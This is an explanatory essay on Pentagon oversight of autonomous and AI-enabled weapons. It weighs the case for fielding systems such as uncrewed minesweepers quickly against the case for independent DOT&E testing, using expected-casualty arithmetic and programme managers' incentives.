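The staffing problem matters for testing because, officials told the auditors, the department's Responsible AI division was responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors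 they had problems during that period that the council could have helped with. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define how the council works and to deal with the staff shortage.

### The case for speed

People who want faster fielding can point to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, which puts the average time to get a new weapon to the troops at 12 years, too slow to keep up with changing technology. Troops use older equipment while they wait, and some may die doing jobs a machine could have done.

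Suppose that in wartime an uncrewed minesweeper would save ten sailors a year by keeping crews out of minefields. Holding it back for a six-month sea trial would then lead to five more deaths. If the trial has a 20% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise kill 15 people, it would prevent three deaths on average. On those numbers, the Navy should field the vehicle and keep testing it in service.

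This argument is much weaker against a search in simulation. If a two-week search has the same 20% chance of finding the fault, the delay leads to about 0.4 deaths and the search still prevents three. The search may cause no delay if testers get the software early enough to do it during development. The argument also holds only in wartime, because in peacetime a six-month delay in delivering a minesweeper leads to few deaths or none.

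Early use can also reveal faults much sooner than a test range. If a failure happens once in 10,000 sorties, a fleet that flies 100,000 sorties a year would see it after about five weeks on average, whereas a range that runs 1,000 trials a year would take ten years. Fielding early is a very good way to find faults this rare, as long as the vehicles are cheap, nobody is likely to be hurt and someone records what went wrong. An air-defence battery doesn't meet these conditions, because its first failure might be to shoot down an airliner.

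The last argument is that much of the oversight was redundant. Breaking Defense quotes Hegseth's finding that DOT&E had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the department. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Each service has its own operational testers, who plan and run the trials, and a second office that rereads their paperwork could easily add months without finding anything.

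### The case for independent testing

Programme managers have reasons not to look for rare failures. Suppose a drone has a fault that appears once in 100,000 flights. If the manager runs only the 1,000 planned test flights, there is a 99% chance that the fault stays hidden and doesn't delay the programme. A thorough search might have a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it would mean a delay, a repair and difficult questions from Congress. The manager may have moved to another job by the time the fleet has flown enough for an accident to become likely.

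Even an honest manager who shares the optimistic assumptions that GAO describes has little reason to pay for a search for rare failures, because he believes the drone is safe. The incentive not to search matters less for common failures, because ordinary trials will expose them whether or not the manager wants to know.

The services' own testers are independent of the programme manager, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon. DOT&E reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A second check is wasteful if it repeats the first one's work with the same assumptions. The strongest case for the office is that it can demand tests the service left out, such as one with a stronger jammer or a hovering target. It needs enough experts to do that well.

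Early use is also a poor substitute for a search when failures are very rare or an enemy has to trigger them. The fleet with 100,000 sorties a year would take ten years on average to encounter a failure that occurs once in a million sorties. A weakness to decoys might not appear until a war, and by then every vehicle with the same software would have it.

Late repairs usually cost more, especially for sensors, computers and other hardware, so the case for finding faults before production is strongest there. If a patrol boat misidentifies vessels because of a coding error, the Navy can send the same correction to three prototypes or 300 boats. But if the boat needs a different camera to cope with a low sun and 300 have already been built, the Navy has to buy and fit 300 cameras and then repeat some of its tests.

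Nobody appears to have published a comparison of accidents in programmes that DOT&E oversaw with accidents in those it didn't. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the office concentrates on the largest programmes, which tend to be more complex, and because its staff may discover faults that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.
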